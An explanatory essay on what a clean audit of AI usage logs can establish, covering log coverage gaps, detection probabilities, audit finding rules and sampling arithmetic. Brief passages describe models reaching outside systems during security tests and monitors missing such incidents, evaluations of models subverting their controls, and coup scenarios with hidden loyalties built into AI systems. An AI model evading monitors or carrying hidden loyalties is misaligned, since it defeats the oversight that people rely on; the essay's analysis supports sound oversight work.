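# What a clean audit of AI usage logs can and cannot establish

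## Usage logs, audits and the meaning of a clean result

A usage log records what people asked an AI system to do, what the system answered and did, when, and for whom. Companies that build AI systems keep these logs, and so do many of the businesses and government agencies that use the systems. An audit is a search of the log for misuse, which here means any use of the system that breaks a stated rule. The person responsible may be an outside customer, an employee or a public official, and sometimes an AI agent acts on that person's behalf. An audit has a clean result when the auditors report that they found no misuse of the kind they looked for. How much that result should reassure anyone depends on how likely the audit was to find misuse if there had been any.

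### What a log holds

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sells business customers access to the Compliance API, an interface that lets their security staff retrieve records of how their organisation uses Claude. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes the record of a single session in those two products, where Claude works as an agent. The record's content consists of the user's prompts, the model's responses, and the tool calls, which are actions the model took through other software, such as a web search. Its metadata includes the user's verified identity and email address and the time of each exchange. An auditor can use the record to tell which employee asked for what, when they asked, and what came back.

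Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ* lists several gaps in the record. Transcripts leave out the model's reasoning text. Images and PDFs appear only as placeholders or not at all, and long tool inputs and results are cut off at 10,000 bytes unless the auditor requests more. If a user deletes a chat, the record keeps an entry for it but not the text. For a session on an employee's own machine, the transcript shows what Claude received and returned, but not anything that happened on the device without reaching Anthropic's servers. An activity feed goes back as far as six years, but it records events, such as opening a chat or uploading a file, without the text of the conversation.

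Coverage, the share of all actual use that is logged and open to the audit, is easy to overestimate because some use leaves no transcript in the logs. The Compliance API does not capture Claude Code sessions that run through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud platforms, or sessions under an agreement that Anthropic will retain no data. In some accounts an administrator can switch off activity recording, and with small exceptions, activity during that time cannot be recovered later. One exception useful to an auditor is that the feed still records who changed the setting and when.

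One provider's log also cannot show what people did with another provider's system. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which oversees the US tax agency, recommended that the agency search its network traffic logs for staff visits to outside sites, as part of complying with guidance on generative AI. An employee who pastes confidential tax data into a public chatbot leaves a trace in the traffic log but not in the log of the agency's own AI tools. Coverage can also grow. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other forms of agentic use by its own staff, but does not state how much of that use is still not covered.

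### Who does the looking

The developer sees the most records, from many customers as well as its own staff. There are far more than people could read, so it relies on monitors, which are automated classifiers or AI models that read logs and flag suspect records for human review. In one investigation, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts.

A customer can see only its own organisation's usage logs. Anthropic applies the same limit to government customers, whose log requests return events for a single organisation. But the customer has context that helps it interpret the logs. For example, a request for a list of unpatched servers looks less suspicious when the auditor knows that the person asking maintains the servers.

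AI companies have more recently begun to admit outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company has begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and that METR will publish its risk assessments. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a similar pilot with four organisations in November 2026. Readers of these evaluators' reports need to check what the evaluators were looking for. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls placed on them. If Apollo found nothing, that would be evidence about the models' conduct, but it would give the public very little evidence about whether an executive had misused one.

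In US government departments, auditing AI use can fall to an inspector general, an independent office that investigates waste, fraud and abuse. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) examined how Department of Veterans Affairs staff used two general-purpose chat tools in patient care. The inspectors found 135 prompts in an internal application for sharing prompts, 79 of them clinical. The department did not centrally evaluate prompts or outputs, and it could not measure how widely staff used the tools for clinical work. The review was about patient safety rather than misuse, but it illustrates a general difficulty with audits. If the inspectors had searched the 79 clinical prompts for misuse and found none, that result would have applied only to prompts that staff were willing to share with colleagues.

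### From act to report

An act of misuse appears in an auditor's report only if seven conditions are met. The person must commit it on a covered system, and the system must log it accurately. The record must fall within the sampling frame, the list of records from which the audit draws its sample, and the auditors must select it. A reviewer or monitor must recognise it as suspect. The auditors must then judge it a violation under their rules and report it.

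The chance that the act reaches the report is the product of seven probabilities, one for each step. Each is the chance that the step succeeds, given that all the earlier steps did. The values below are invented for illustration, and two are set to 1 to keep the example simple.

| Step | Chance that it succeeds | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The act happens on a covered system | 0.90 | 0.90 |
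| The system logs it truthfully | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| The record falls in the sampling frame | 1 | 0.86 |
| The audit selects the record | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| A reviewer or monitor recognises it | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| The auditors judge it a violation | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| The auditors report it | 1 | 0.21 |

The act has about a 21% chance of being reported, even though these rates are respectable for an audit team and reading half of all records would take extraordinary effort. Roughly four times in five, then, the audit comes back clean despite the violation. If reviewers never missed anything, the chance of a report would rise only to 34%, because the other steps would still lose cases at the same rate. The overall chance cannot exceed the success rate of the weakest step, however much the other steps improve.

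The 0.6 in the table is the reviewers' sensitivity, the chance that they recognise a violation in a record they examine. The false alarm rate is the share of innocent records that they flag. A monitor could reach perfect sensitivity by flagging everything, but human reviewers would then still have to check every record. Even a false alarm rate of 1% produces 10,000 false flags in a million innocent records. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide for companies that must report to regulators, asks for both figures where AI models monitor other AI models. Its chapter on human insiders asks instead whether the company logs all interactions and analyses them for unusual patterns. A reader of a clean result needs both sets of answers, because even an accurate monitor cannot detect violations in sessions that nobody recorded.

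Real reviews have failed at several points in this chain. When Anthropic first scanned for cases in which its models had reached outside systems during security tests, it missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Tests on the known incidents showed that some newer monitors would have failed to recognise one of them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that kept flagged conversations from reaching any reviewer.

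### Three claims that sound alike

People often take a clean result to mean more than the auditors established. "We found no misuse" reports only what the auditors found. Auditors who read just ten records could honestly say it if none of those records showed misuse.

"Misuse is rarer than a stated rate" is a claim about prevalence, the share of records that contain misuse. Supporting it requires a random sample from a known sampling frame and an estimate of how often auditors miss misuse in the records they read. If a company has a million logged sessions, its auditors might read 3,000 of them, chosen at random, and find no violations. Assuming they missed nothing, standard sampling arithmetic lets them conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about one session in a thousand contains misuse. This is useful, but the log could still contain several hundred violations, and the result gives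 no bound on misuse outside the log.

To support the claim "There was no misuse" from the audit alone, the auditors would need a detection probability close to one for even a single act. Detection probability is the chance that the whole audit reports at least one violation if a stated number of violations of a stated kind exist. In the worked example, it is 21% for one act. Someone who initially thought there was a 10% chance that one such act had taken place, and otherwise none, should still think it about 8% likely after the clean result. Whether the difference between a low rate and none matters depends on the harm. A hospital worried about sloppy use of patient data can accept a low rate, but showing that the rate is low may not help when misuse does its damage in one session.

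### Three kinds of people to catch

An audit has no single detection probability, because the chances along the chain depend on who is breaking the rule.

The first group is careless employees, who more or less know the policy on confidential data but ignore it when they are busy. They break the rule often and don't hide it. If an audit has a 21% chance of reporting each act, independently of the others, it has about a 90% chance of reporting at least one of ten. If the first two steps instead depend on the person, for example because an employee always uses the same uncovered tool, that chance falls to about 80% and can never exceed 86%, however many times the employee breaks the rule. A decent audit should still find carelessness on this scale, so a clean result is meaningful evidence against it.

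A determined outsider, such as a customer looking for help with a cyberattack, acts rarely and tries to look ordinary. This person usually has no control over the log, so the early steps still work, but reviewers may not recognise the act when they see it. If their chance of recognising it drops from 0.6 to 0.1 and the other values in the table stay the same, the chance of a report falls to about 3%. An audit that was informative about carelessness therefore provides almost no information about this kind of misuse.

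A senior insider is even harder to catch, because a chief executive or minister may influence every step: which systems the organisation logs, which records the auditors receive, what counts as a violation and what goes into the report. If any one step is zero, the whole product is zero, however good the others are. Developers do not claim to have solved this problem. Delaney and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement from February 2026 that defending against sophisticated insiders would take security investments beyond those it had made.

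The concern about people at that level comes largely from *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI. The report starts from the observation that even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants, whose power to refuse orders is a check on whoever gives them. AI systems able to do the same work could remove that check. A leader might staff an institution with AI systems loyal only to the leader, or build hidden loyalties into systems that others use. A small group might also keep exclusive access to the AI most capable at weapons design, strategy or hacking. Forethought sees the greatest danger from heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects, who are also the people best placed to shape an audit.

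In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) raise a related concern about internal deployment, their term for making an AI system available only within the company that developed it. They warn that power could build up undetected inside such a company and eventually disrupt democratic institutions. Outsiders see little of this internal use, so the company's own log may be the main evidence of it.

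Both works argue from scenarios rather than documented cases. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that all its risk factors depended on AI far more capable than what then existed. That gap has since narrowed in at least one respect. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic internally used Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own, for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026, and then released it only to a small set of partners. The stated reason, to avoid speeding up cyberattacks, is respectable, but the decision also meant that for some weeks very few people had access to a strong hacking capability.

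Forethought's proposals include logging internal AI use and reviewing it afterwards, though it acknowledges that the review would be hard. Planning to seize power can look like lobbying, and searching for a software flaw looks much the same whether the searcher means to repair it or exploit it. Some misuse might become visible only over many sessions. Forethought therefore wants reviewers to look at patterns of activity together with each user's role and duties. An audit that judges each record separately could miss nearly all misuse of this kind, even if it covered every record. To find hidden loyalties already in a model, auditors would need to inspect the model, its training data and the code that trained it, rather than usage logs.

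Forethought acknowledges the objection that a leader strong enough to attempt a coup may be strong enough to dismantle the safeguards first. It replies that some safeguards can't be removed without other people's consent, and that many leaders might seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. The value of a clean result therefore depends largely on the kind of leader involved. A log that nobody can secretly switch off may deter an opportunist, and a clean result from it is some evidence that no attempt was made. But a determined leader who controls the log can produce the same result by tampering with it, unless the tampering leaves a record that someone outside the leader's control can read.

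## What counts as a finding

An auditor who has read every record in an honest log still has to decide which ones to report. A finding is a case that the audit's rules require auditors to report as a violation, so two teams with different rules can read the same conversations and publish different totals. A count of zero means little to a reader who doesn't know the rules. Accountants and government auditors faced this problem long before AI, and much of their vocabulary also applies to usage logs.

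### The four elements of a finding

*Government Auditing Standards*, the rulebook for audits of government programmes issued by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes four elements of a finding. The criteria are what should have happened, according to a law, contract, policy or similar standard. The condition is what did happen. The cause explains the gap between the two, and the effect is the actual or potential consequence.

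Suppose an insurer gives its staff an AI assistant, and an employee loads a neighbour's claim file and asks for a list of diagnoses. The criteria are in the insurer's policy, which lets employees use claim files only for their own cases. The auditors establish the condition from the usage log, which holds the request and the answer, and from the case system, which shows that the claim was assigned to a colleague. The cause may be that the assistant lets any employee open any file. The effect is that the employee now knows a neighbour's medical history and might pass it on.

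If the insurer had never written that policy, the conversation and the harm would be the same, but the auditors would have no criteria and so no finding, unless a privacy law applied. GAO allows weak internal controls to be findings, so an audit can have findings without having found any misuse. For example, the auditors could report that the assistant opens any file for anyone, even if nobody had taken advantage of it. The cause can also affect the number of findings. If fifty employees used the same loophole, one audit team might report fifty violations and another a single control failure.

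Effect is often the hardest element to establish from a log, because the log may end with the AI's answer. In its September threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) tries to estimate "uplift", meaning how much more harm someone did with AI than they would have done without it.

### When a violation is too small to matter

Financial auditors concentrate on material errors. In *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), staff at the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, define an error as material if there is a good chance that a reasonable reader of the accounts would think it mattered. Some companies and auditors had come to treat errors below 5% as immaterial. The staff give the example of a company whose errors overstate its net income by 4%, and say that the percentage does not settle whether those errors are material.

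They accept a 5% threshold as a first step. But a smaller error can be material if it turns a loss into a profit, raises managers' pay or hides an unlawful transaction. Deliberate errors by management deserve particular attention, because managers presumably make them because they think investors would care about the difference.

An AI audit that reports "no material misuse" has applied some threshold for what counts as material, and a percentage of sessions would be a poor one. If a chief executive used three sessions out of a million to search employees' messages for the source of a leak, most readers would want to know, even though the rate is tiny. An accountant can sensibly compare an error in dollars with a company's total earnings, but a large number of harmless sessions doesn't reduce the harm done in one bad session.

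The SEC staff also want auditors to consider errors together as well as one at a time, since several small ones can make the accounts misleading. In a usage log, the equivalent might be twenty harmless-looking requests that together identify a journalist's sources.

### How much the auditors vouch for

Accountants also distinguish between levels of assurance, meaning how firmly they stand behind a conclusion. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), an international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial information, defines two levels, reasonable and limited. In a separate service called agreed-upon procedures, the accountant carries out steps agreed with the client and reports the results, but gives no assurance. The sample wordings below show how each kind of report might read for an AI log.

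| Type of work | What the accountant does | How the result might read |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | Gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low | "In our opinion, staff use of the system complied with the policy in all material respects." |
| Limited assurance | Does less work and accepts a higher risk | "Nothing came to our attention to suggest a material breach of the policy." |
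| Agreed-upon procedures | Carries out the agreed steps and reports the facts | "We read 500 sessions chosen at random from the March log. None contained a customer's account number." |

Agreed-upon procedures give no assurance, even when the accountant performs them perfectly. AUASB, Australia's auditing standards board, explains that the accountant does not choose the procedures by assessing materiality and risk, so cannot judge whether the evidence is enough for a conclusion. Under XRB's *ISRS (NZ) 4400*, the New Zealand standard for this work, readers draw their own conclusions. GAO reminds auditors that these reports must include a warning that additional procedures might have revealed other matters. Researchers have also proposed assurance levels for AI audits.

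A company's statement about its own AI logs usually comes closest to agreed-upon procedures. When Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for security incidents, it published the steps. It scanned for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The search found the four known incidents again. Readers learn what the company did and found, but no outside practitioner agreed to the steps or carried them out.

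Other statements sound more like limited assurance. After press reports that Israel's military was using Microsoft's technology to target civilians in Gaza, Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its cloud and AI services to harm people there, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms of service. The company had interviewed dozens of employees, assessed documents and hired an outside firm. Gizmodo pointed out that Microsoft did not name the firm. Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers, or what the ministry did in a government cloud that other companies supplied.

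About three months later, The Guardian reported allegations that a military unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store phone calls collected through mass surveillance. Microsoft said its standard terms prohibited this and opened a second review. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had now found evidence supporting parts of the newspaper's account. The reviewers found this evidence in Microsoft's own business records and did not open the customer's content.

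Nothing in Microsoft's account suggests that the rule changed between the two reviews, but the first was mainly about harm to people in Gaza, while the second tested a precise allegation. Microsoft then switched off some of the ministry's services, although Smith did not say that the ministry had broken the terms. Auditors who counted only declared breaches could therefore still have reported none.

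### One set of conversations, three totals

Suppose a company's monitor flags 100 conversations in three months and reviewers read them all. Under the narrowest rule, they report a conversation only if the user shows clear intent to harm someone. No user does, so there are no findings.

If any breach of written policy counts as a finding, the reviewers report nine conversations. In six, employees pasted in customer records that are banned from the system, and in three, they used a colleague's login.

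If a finding is any pattern that needs an explanation, the total rises to 40. The 31 extra conversations don't appear to break any rule, but a careful reviewer would want to ask about them. In one, a manager had the assistant summarise a single employee's messages for the sixth time that week. In another, an engineer asked about weaknesses in servers that a different team runs. The remaining 60 conversations are plainly innocent, such as those about exercises from a security course.

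| Rule for counting | Findings | What the company could truthfully announce |
|---|---|---|
| Clear intent to harm | 0 | "We found no malicious use." |
| Any breach of written policy | 9 | "We found nine policy breaches." |
| Any pattern that needs an explanation | 40 | "We identified 40 conversations that need explaining." |

The choice of rule also changes the detection probability. In the earlier seven-step example, auditors who recognised a suspect record had an 80% chance of judging it a violation, and a single act had a 21% chance of reaching the report. If the rule required clear intent, and only one offender in twenty revealed any, those chances would fall to 5% and about 1%. A clean result under this rule would give almost no information about people who don't reveal their intent.

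The total of 40 is misleading in the other direction. Suppose the auditors interview the people behind the 31 unexplained conversations and learn that 27 had a good reason, three broke the policy in ways the transcript didn't reveal, and one remains unexplained. Anyone who took the 40 as a count of wrongdoing would have been wrong about at least 27 of them. The number of policy breaches also rises from nine to 12, so even a rule that counts only breaches of written policy gives different totals depending on how many questions the auditors ask.

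### Cases that are hard to classify

Some questions are dual-use, meaning they can serve good or bad ends. For example, a vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack might ask about the same virus in the same words. Anthropic's staff read 62 flagged contractor conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse, but The Next Web reports that they identified a handful of them as potentially dual-use.

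The company's September 2026 threat intelligence report described attempts to use Anthropic's models for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to WDBO, a Florida radio station. The evidence in those cases may well have been stronger. But without the rule for telling the two kinds of case apart, readers can't tell how the company would classify a new conversation that fell between them. Auditors could report such a conversation as unresolved and state what would settle it, such as confirmation of the user's employer and project.

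Red-teamers attack a system with its owner's permission to expose weaknesses, so their logs are full of apparent misuse. Most of the high-risk transcripts in Anthropic's contractor review came from its own teams or from red-teaming exercises, and counting them as violations would have made any real ones hard to find. But auditors who excuse everyone with the right job title could miss a tester who is misusing the system. The Next Web reports that Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its vendors. It would be safer for auditors to check each conversation against the tester's assigned task, and to publish how many conversations they excluded as authorised testing.

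Conduct can be harmful without breaking any written rule. GAO uses the word "abuse" for behaviour that a prudent person would consider improper but that involves no fraud or breach of a law, regulation, contract or grant agreement. One of its examples is asking staff to run a supervisor's personal errands. Because judging abuse is subjective, GAO doesn't require auditors to look for it in performance audits, though they may report it if they come across it. If an official has an agency's AI system write business plans for a relative and no rule forbids it, an audit that looks only for breaches would come back clean.

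Written rules change, too. Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks* describes how Anthropic replaced a blanket ban on political content with narrower limits on deceptive or disruptive uses. An ordinary campaign leaflet could have been a violation before the change and acceptable afterwards. A fall in violations might then be due only to the new wording.

The rules offer least protection when the person who writes them also orders the misuse. Suppose an agency head signs a memo that allows staff to compile files on the agency's critics with AI, and then orders the files. If the memo is the auditors' only criterion, every conversation complies. The auditors need criteria that the agency head can't rewrite, and GAO lets them use laws and regulations as well as internal practice. GAO also lists poorly designed criteria as a common cause of problems, so auditors can criticise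 the memo itself. But they may not feel free to, because an audit office's position within the government body it examines can create what GAO calls a "structural threat" to objectivity.

Senior people can also approve exceptions for respectable reasons. Microsoft disclosed that after the attacks of October 7, 2023, it gave the Israeli government emergency support outside their commercial relationship to help rescue hostages. It approved some requests, refused others and later concluded that it had followed its principles. An audit against ordinary commercial terms might not be able to assess such help, so auditors should list these exceptions separately and name the standard they applied.

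### Choosing a rule and disclosing it

A narrow definition protects people from false accusations, which can hurt an employee even after the employee is cleared. In the example, the broad rule put 27 innocent conversations under suspicion. A narrow definition also makes counts easier to compare, because two reviewers are more likely to agree on whether someone pasted in customer records than on whether a pattern looks odd. With a broad rule, a company that asks more questions can look worse than a careless competitor.

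But requiring clear intent is a poor way to narrow the definition, because intent is hard to judge from a transcript and GAO leaves it to the courts to decide whether an act is fraud. Auditors are better placed to establish that someone broke a written policy.

A broad definition of a finding is more likely to catch serious misuse that may never produce an obvious breach, such as the preparations for seizing power that worry Forethought. It also gives the people who write the policy less control over the result. The drawback is that the total partly depends on how suspicious the reviewers are.

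Auditors need to state what they are counting, whichever rule they choose. Anthropic disclosed that it sent NCMEC, the US clearinghouse for reports of child sexual abuse, 5,005 pieces of content in the second half of 2025 and 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026. A report might cover several pieces of content, or perhaps none in a grooming case, so readers can't tell from the two totals how much the underlying activity grew. Counts of searches in US surveillance databases also depend on the choice of unit.

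The newer figures do distinguish between 12,614 reports that came from matching known material and 2,018 that came from a classifier that looks for new material. If the company improves the classifier, readers can check whether any increase in reports is confined to that second category.

This kind of breakdown would also let readers see how a narrow count differs from a broad one. For the 100 conversations, the auditors could report that 60 looked innocent without any explanation, 27 had a good explanation, 12 broke the policy and one was unresolved, and that none showed clear intent to harm. They should publish the wording of the policy, the date it took effect and the evidence they accepted as an explanation. Readers also need to know who made the final decision on each case, especially if that person's own conversations were in the log.

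## What zero findings in a sample imply

AI usage logs are usually too long to read in full, so auditors read a sample. If the sample is random and they find no misuse in it, they can calculate how much misuse the log might still contain.

Suppose a company's log holds 10 million sessions, 50 of which contain misuse. The auditors don't know this, but assuming a number lets us calculate how often they would miss all 50.

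### The chance of catching anything

If p is the prevalence of misuse and s is the reviewers' sensitivity, one random draw produces a finding with probability ps and fails to with probability 1 − ps. If the auditors draw n sessions independently, the chance that every draw fails is (1 − ps)ⁿ. The detection probability is what remains:

detection probability = 1 − (1 − ps)ⁿ

The formula takes for granted the other steps between an act and a report, such as accurate logging.

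In the example, prevalence is 50 in 10 million, or 0.0005%. If reviewers read 10,000 random sessions and never miss a violation, they still have about a 95% chance of finding none. At five minutes a session, the review would take more than 800 hours.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) uses the same arithmetic to plan a different kind of audit. Auditors would question researchers at AI companies about projects in which AI may have done much of the work. A team could fail if none of its members could explain an important part of its project. The first three rows below come from the paper and show how many randomly chosen audits are needed for a given chance of finding at least one failure. The last row applies the calculation to the example log, again assuming perfect reviewers.

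| Share of cases that are bad | For a 50% chance of catching one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 0.0005% (the example log) | about 138,000 | about 450,000 | about 880,000 |

Bodkin and colleagues are mainly worried about a general loss of understanding. If that loss affected 25% of projects, 17 audits a quarter would almost certainly reveal it. The misuse in the example log is 50,000 times rarer, so the sample would have to be roughly 50,000 times larger to detect it as reliably.

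### The rule of three

Auditors who find nothing want to know how common misuse could still be. They usually calculate the prevalence at which a clean result would have been only 5% likely.

If reviewers miss nothing, a random sample of n log entries has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of being clean, where p is the prevalence. Setting this to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. A clean result would have been less than 5% likely at any higher prevalence, so statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound.

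Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in a 1983 paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) revisits an example from that paper about contrast agents, which are substances that make medical scans clearer. An established agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new agent has caused none in its first 167. The upper bound on the new agent's risk is 3/167, or 1.8%, which is 12 times the old agent's known risk. If doctors had given those 167 patients the old agent, there would still have been a 78% chance of no serious reaction, so the clean record is very weak evidence that the new agent is safer.

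Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) gave surgeons the same reminder as keyhole surgery spread. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, they applied the rule to published series of operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The upper bound on the risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the series. They recommend the rule for samples above 30, although even at 20 it gives 15%, compared with an exact 14%.

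If reviewers recognise only a share s of violations, ps replaces p and the upper bound becomes 3/(ns). For 10,000 clean sessions from the example log, the bound is 0.03%, or 3,000 sessions, if reviewers miss nothing, and 6,000 sessions if they recognise half of the violations they read. A log with 50 violations falls well within both bounds, so neither would reassure someone worried about that many.

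Borrowing a sample size from another field can make this worse. In electronic discovery, the search for relevant documents in a lawsuit, people often promise a "margin of error of ±2%" at 95% confidence. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) points out that this means only that they will take a random sample of 2,400. A margin of two percentage points may be fine for estimating something common, but in the example log it amounts to 200,000 sessions. The rule of three gives a tighter bound for a clean sample of 2,400, but that bound still allows up to 12,500 sessions of misuse.

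Two clean results also can't show whether misuse is becoming rarer. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes this problem in tests of AI models before and after extra training. Two thousand test runs of each model typically produce no failures, so researchers can say that failures are rare in both, but not whether the training helped. The paper proposes altering the model so that failures become common enough to count, then working back to the original rate. Auditors can't raise the rate of misuse among a company's staff in this way. If they find nothing in 10,000 sessions in spring and nothing in another 10,000 in autumn, misuse could still have risen tenfold.

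In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI used an automated audit to look for misbehaviour by a model, rather than misuse by people, in about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations. They found no new kind of misbehaviour. The rule of three would give an upper bound of about 0.0004%, but they used a more careful bound and claimed only to have ruled out new kinds above about 0.003%.

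Their threshold is nearly seven times higher for two reasons. They assumed that the audit would reliably detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it appeared at least ten times in the sample, and they allowed for as many as ten new kinds at once. To keep the total risk of missing any of them at 5%, they had to keep the risk for each at 0.5%. The chance that a kind of misbehaviour appears fewer than ten times falls to 0.5% when its average count is about 20, and 20 in 700,000 is about 0.003%. In a log of 10 million sessions, that is nearly 290 sessions, so the audit could easily have missed something that happened 50 times.

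### When the sample is a large part of the log

The formula with n in the exponent assumes an infinitely large log. A real log is finite, and auditors don't read the same session twice, so each innocent session they read makes the remaining ones slightly more likely to contain misuse. If M of the log's N sessions contain misuse, the exact chance that perfect reviewers find none in a sample of n sessions is the number of ways to choose n sessions from the N − M innocent ones, divided by the number of ways to choose n from all N.

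There is an easier approximation. Each violation has a chance of n/N of landing in the sample and then a chance s of being recognised, so it escapes with probability 1 − sn/N. The chance of catching at least one of the M violations is therefore about

1 − (1 − sn/N)ᴹ

For a 95% chance of catching at least one of the 50 violations, perfect reviewers would have to read about 580,000 sessions, and reviewers who recognise half of violations would have to read about 1.16 million. At five minutes each, even 580,000 sessions would take about 25 people a year. The endless-log formula gives 600,000 instead of 580,000, so auditors who don't know the size of the log can use it and will only slightly overestimate the sample they need.

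The approximation also applies when a company promises to review a fixed share of its log. If it reads 0.2% of sessions, each violation has a 0.2% chance of being selected. Even reviewers who never miss a violation they read would have a 95% chance of catching at least one only after about 1,500 separate violations. An employee who broke the rule once every working day would take about six years to reach that number.

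If the log contains a single violation, the probability of detecting it is sn/N, where n is the number of entries read, N is the total number of entries, and s is the probability that a reviewer recognises a violation when reading it. Reading half the log therefore gives at best a 50% chance of finding it. A 95% chance requires reading 95% of the log without missing a violation. If reviewers recognise fewer than 95% of violations, even reading the entire log would not be enough.

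### Choosing which sessions to read

Auditors who can read only a fixed number of sessions can improve their chances of finding a violation by reading more of the sessions where they expect misuse. Suppose that 200,000 of the 10 million sessions used sensitive permissions, such as access to other people's messages, and that these sessions contain 30 of the 50 violations. The auditors can still read only 10,000 sessions.

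With simple random selection, every session in the log has the same chance of being read. With stratified selection, the auditors divide the log into groups and draw a random sample from each. Sampling each group in proportion to its size ensures that no group is left out, but the detection probability stays at about 5%. It rises only if the auditors sample more heavily from the riskier group. Risk-based selection draws the whole sample from that group.

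| How the auditors choose 10,000 sessions | Detection probability if 30 of the 50 violations are in the sensitive group | Detection probability if none are |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the whole log | 5% | 5% |
| Stratified, with 5,000 from each group | 54% | 2.5% |
| Risk-based, with all 10,000 from the sensitive group | 79% | 0% |

The second column gives the results when auditors guess wrong about where the violations are. If they read only the sensitive group and it holds no violations, their clean result provides no evidence about the rest of the log.

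The stratified sample is a reasonable compromise. If it contains no findings, the upper bound for the sensitive group is 120 sessions. If the auditors had instead sampled from the whole log and drawn only about 200 sessions from that group, the bound would have been about 3,000. The bound for the other 9.8 million sessions is 5,880, looser than simple random sampling would have given.

Bodkin and colleagues also favour a mixture. They expect auditors to follow signs of risk when failures are rare, but want some audits chosen at random or by strata so that trends are meaningful. They would let auditors drop a planned audit if the evidence looks reassuring, unless it was chosen at random. Without that exception, auditors would remove the cases that looked fine, and the rest would no longer be a random sample.

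If auditors find violations in a stratified sample, they have to weight them before estimating prevalence. In the example, each violation from the sensitive group represents 40 sessions, because the auditors read one in 40, and each violation from the other group represents 1,960. Williams and colleagues suggest the same approach for catastrophic failures that occur once in 10 million conversations and would probably not appear in a sample of a million. They would oversample conversations likely to cause trouble and then correct for the oversampling. They warn that even this may fail if the danger comes from a new capability that past conversations never used.

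Dividing a log by time is also useful. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also changing its instructions to the models during those weeks. If misuse varies in the same way, a clean sample from one week in March is poor evidence about misuse in April.

Auditors who sample several groups will overestimate the total if they add up the separate upper bounds. Suppose ten departments have a million sessions each and the auditors find nothing in 1,000 random sessions from each department. The bound for each department is 3,000 sessions, which adds up to 30,000. But together the auditors have read 10,000 clean sessions out of 10 million, which supports a bound of 3,000 for the whole company. The sum is too high because ten samples would be very unlikely to all come back clean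 if every department were near its upper limit. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes the same weakness in medical uses of the rule, where combining several bounds makes the result even more pessimistic.

### Sessions or whole accounts

Auditors also have to decide whether to sample individual sessions or complete accounts. If the 10 million sessions come from 100,000 accounts with 100 sessions each, auditors who can review 10,000 sessions could instead review every session from 100 accounts.

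If reviewers can recognise each violation on its own, they should sample individual sessions rather than whole accounts. If one employee committed all 50 violations, a sample of 10,000 individual sessions would have a 5% chance of including at least one, because every session is equally likely to be drawn. A sample of 100 accounts would have only a 0.1% chance of including that employee. If 50 employees committed one violation each, both methods would have about a 5% chance of including a violation.

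The comparison reverses when misuse is visible only across many sessions. The previous section gave the example of twenty harmless-looking requests that together identify a journalist's sources. Suppose each request is in a separate session and a reviewer has to see at least five of them together to recognize the misuse. If the auditors draw sessions at a rate of one in 1,000, the chance that the sample includes at least five of the twenty is less than one in a billion. If they draw whole accounts at the same rate, the chance is one in 1,000.

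A larger budget hardly helps an audit that uses the wrong method. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (Ma and Zhao, 2026) makes a similar argument about AI models that stand in for laboratory experiments. Some failures appear only when two rare candidates are compared with each other, and an audit of random pairs almost never includes such a comparison. The paper concludes that what an audit can detect depends on the quantity it measures rather than on its budget.

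A chance of one in 1,000 is still poor, so whole-account review makes most sense for a small group chosen by risk. If 100 people in the company can read other employees' messages, the auditors could use the same budget to read every session from all 100. They would then have no sampling error for that group, and the result would depend on whether reviewers recognised what they saw.

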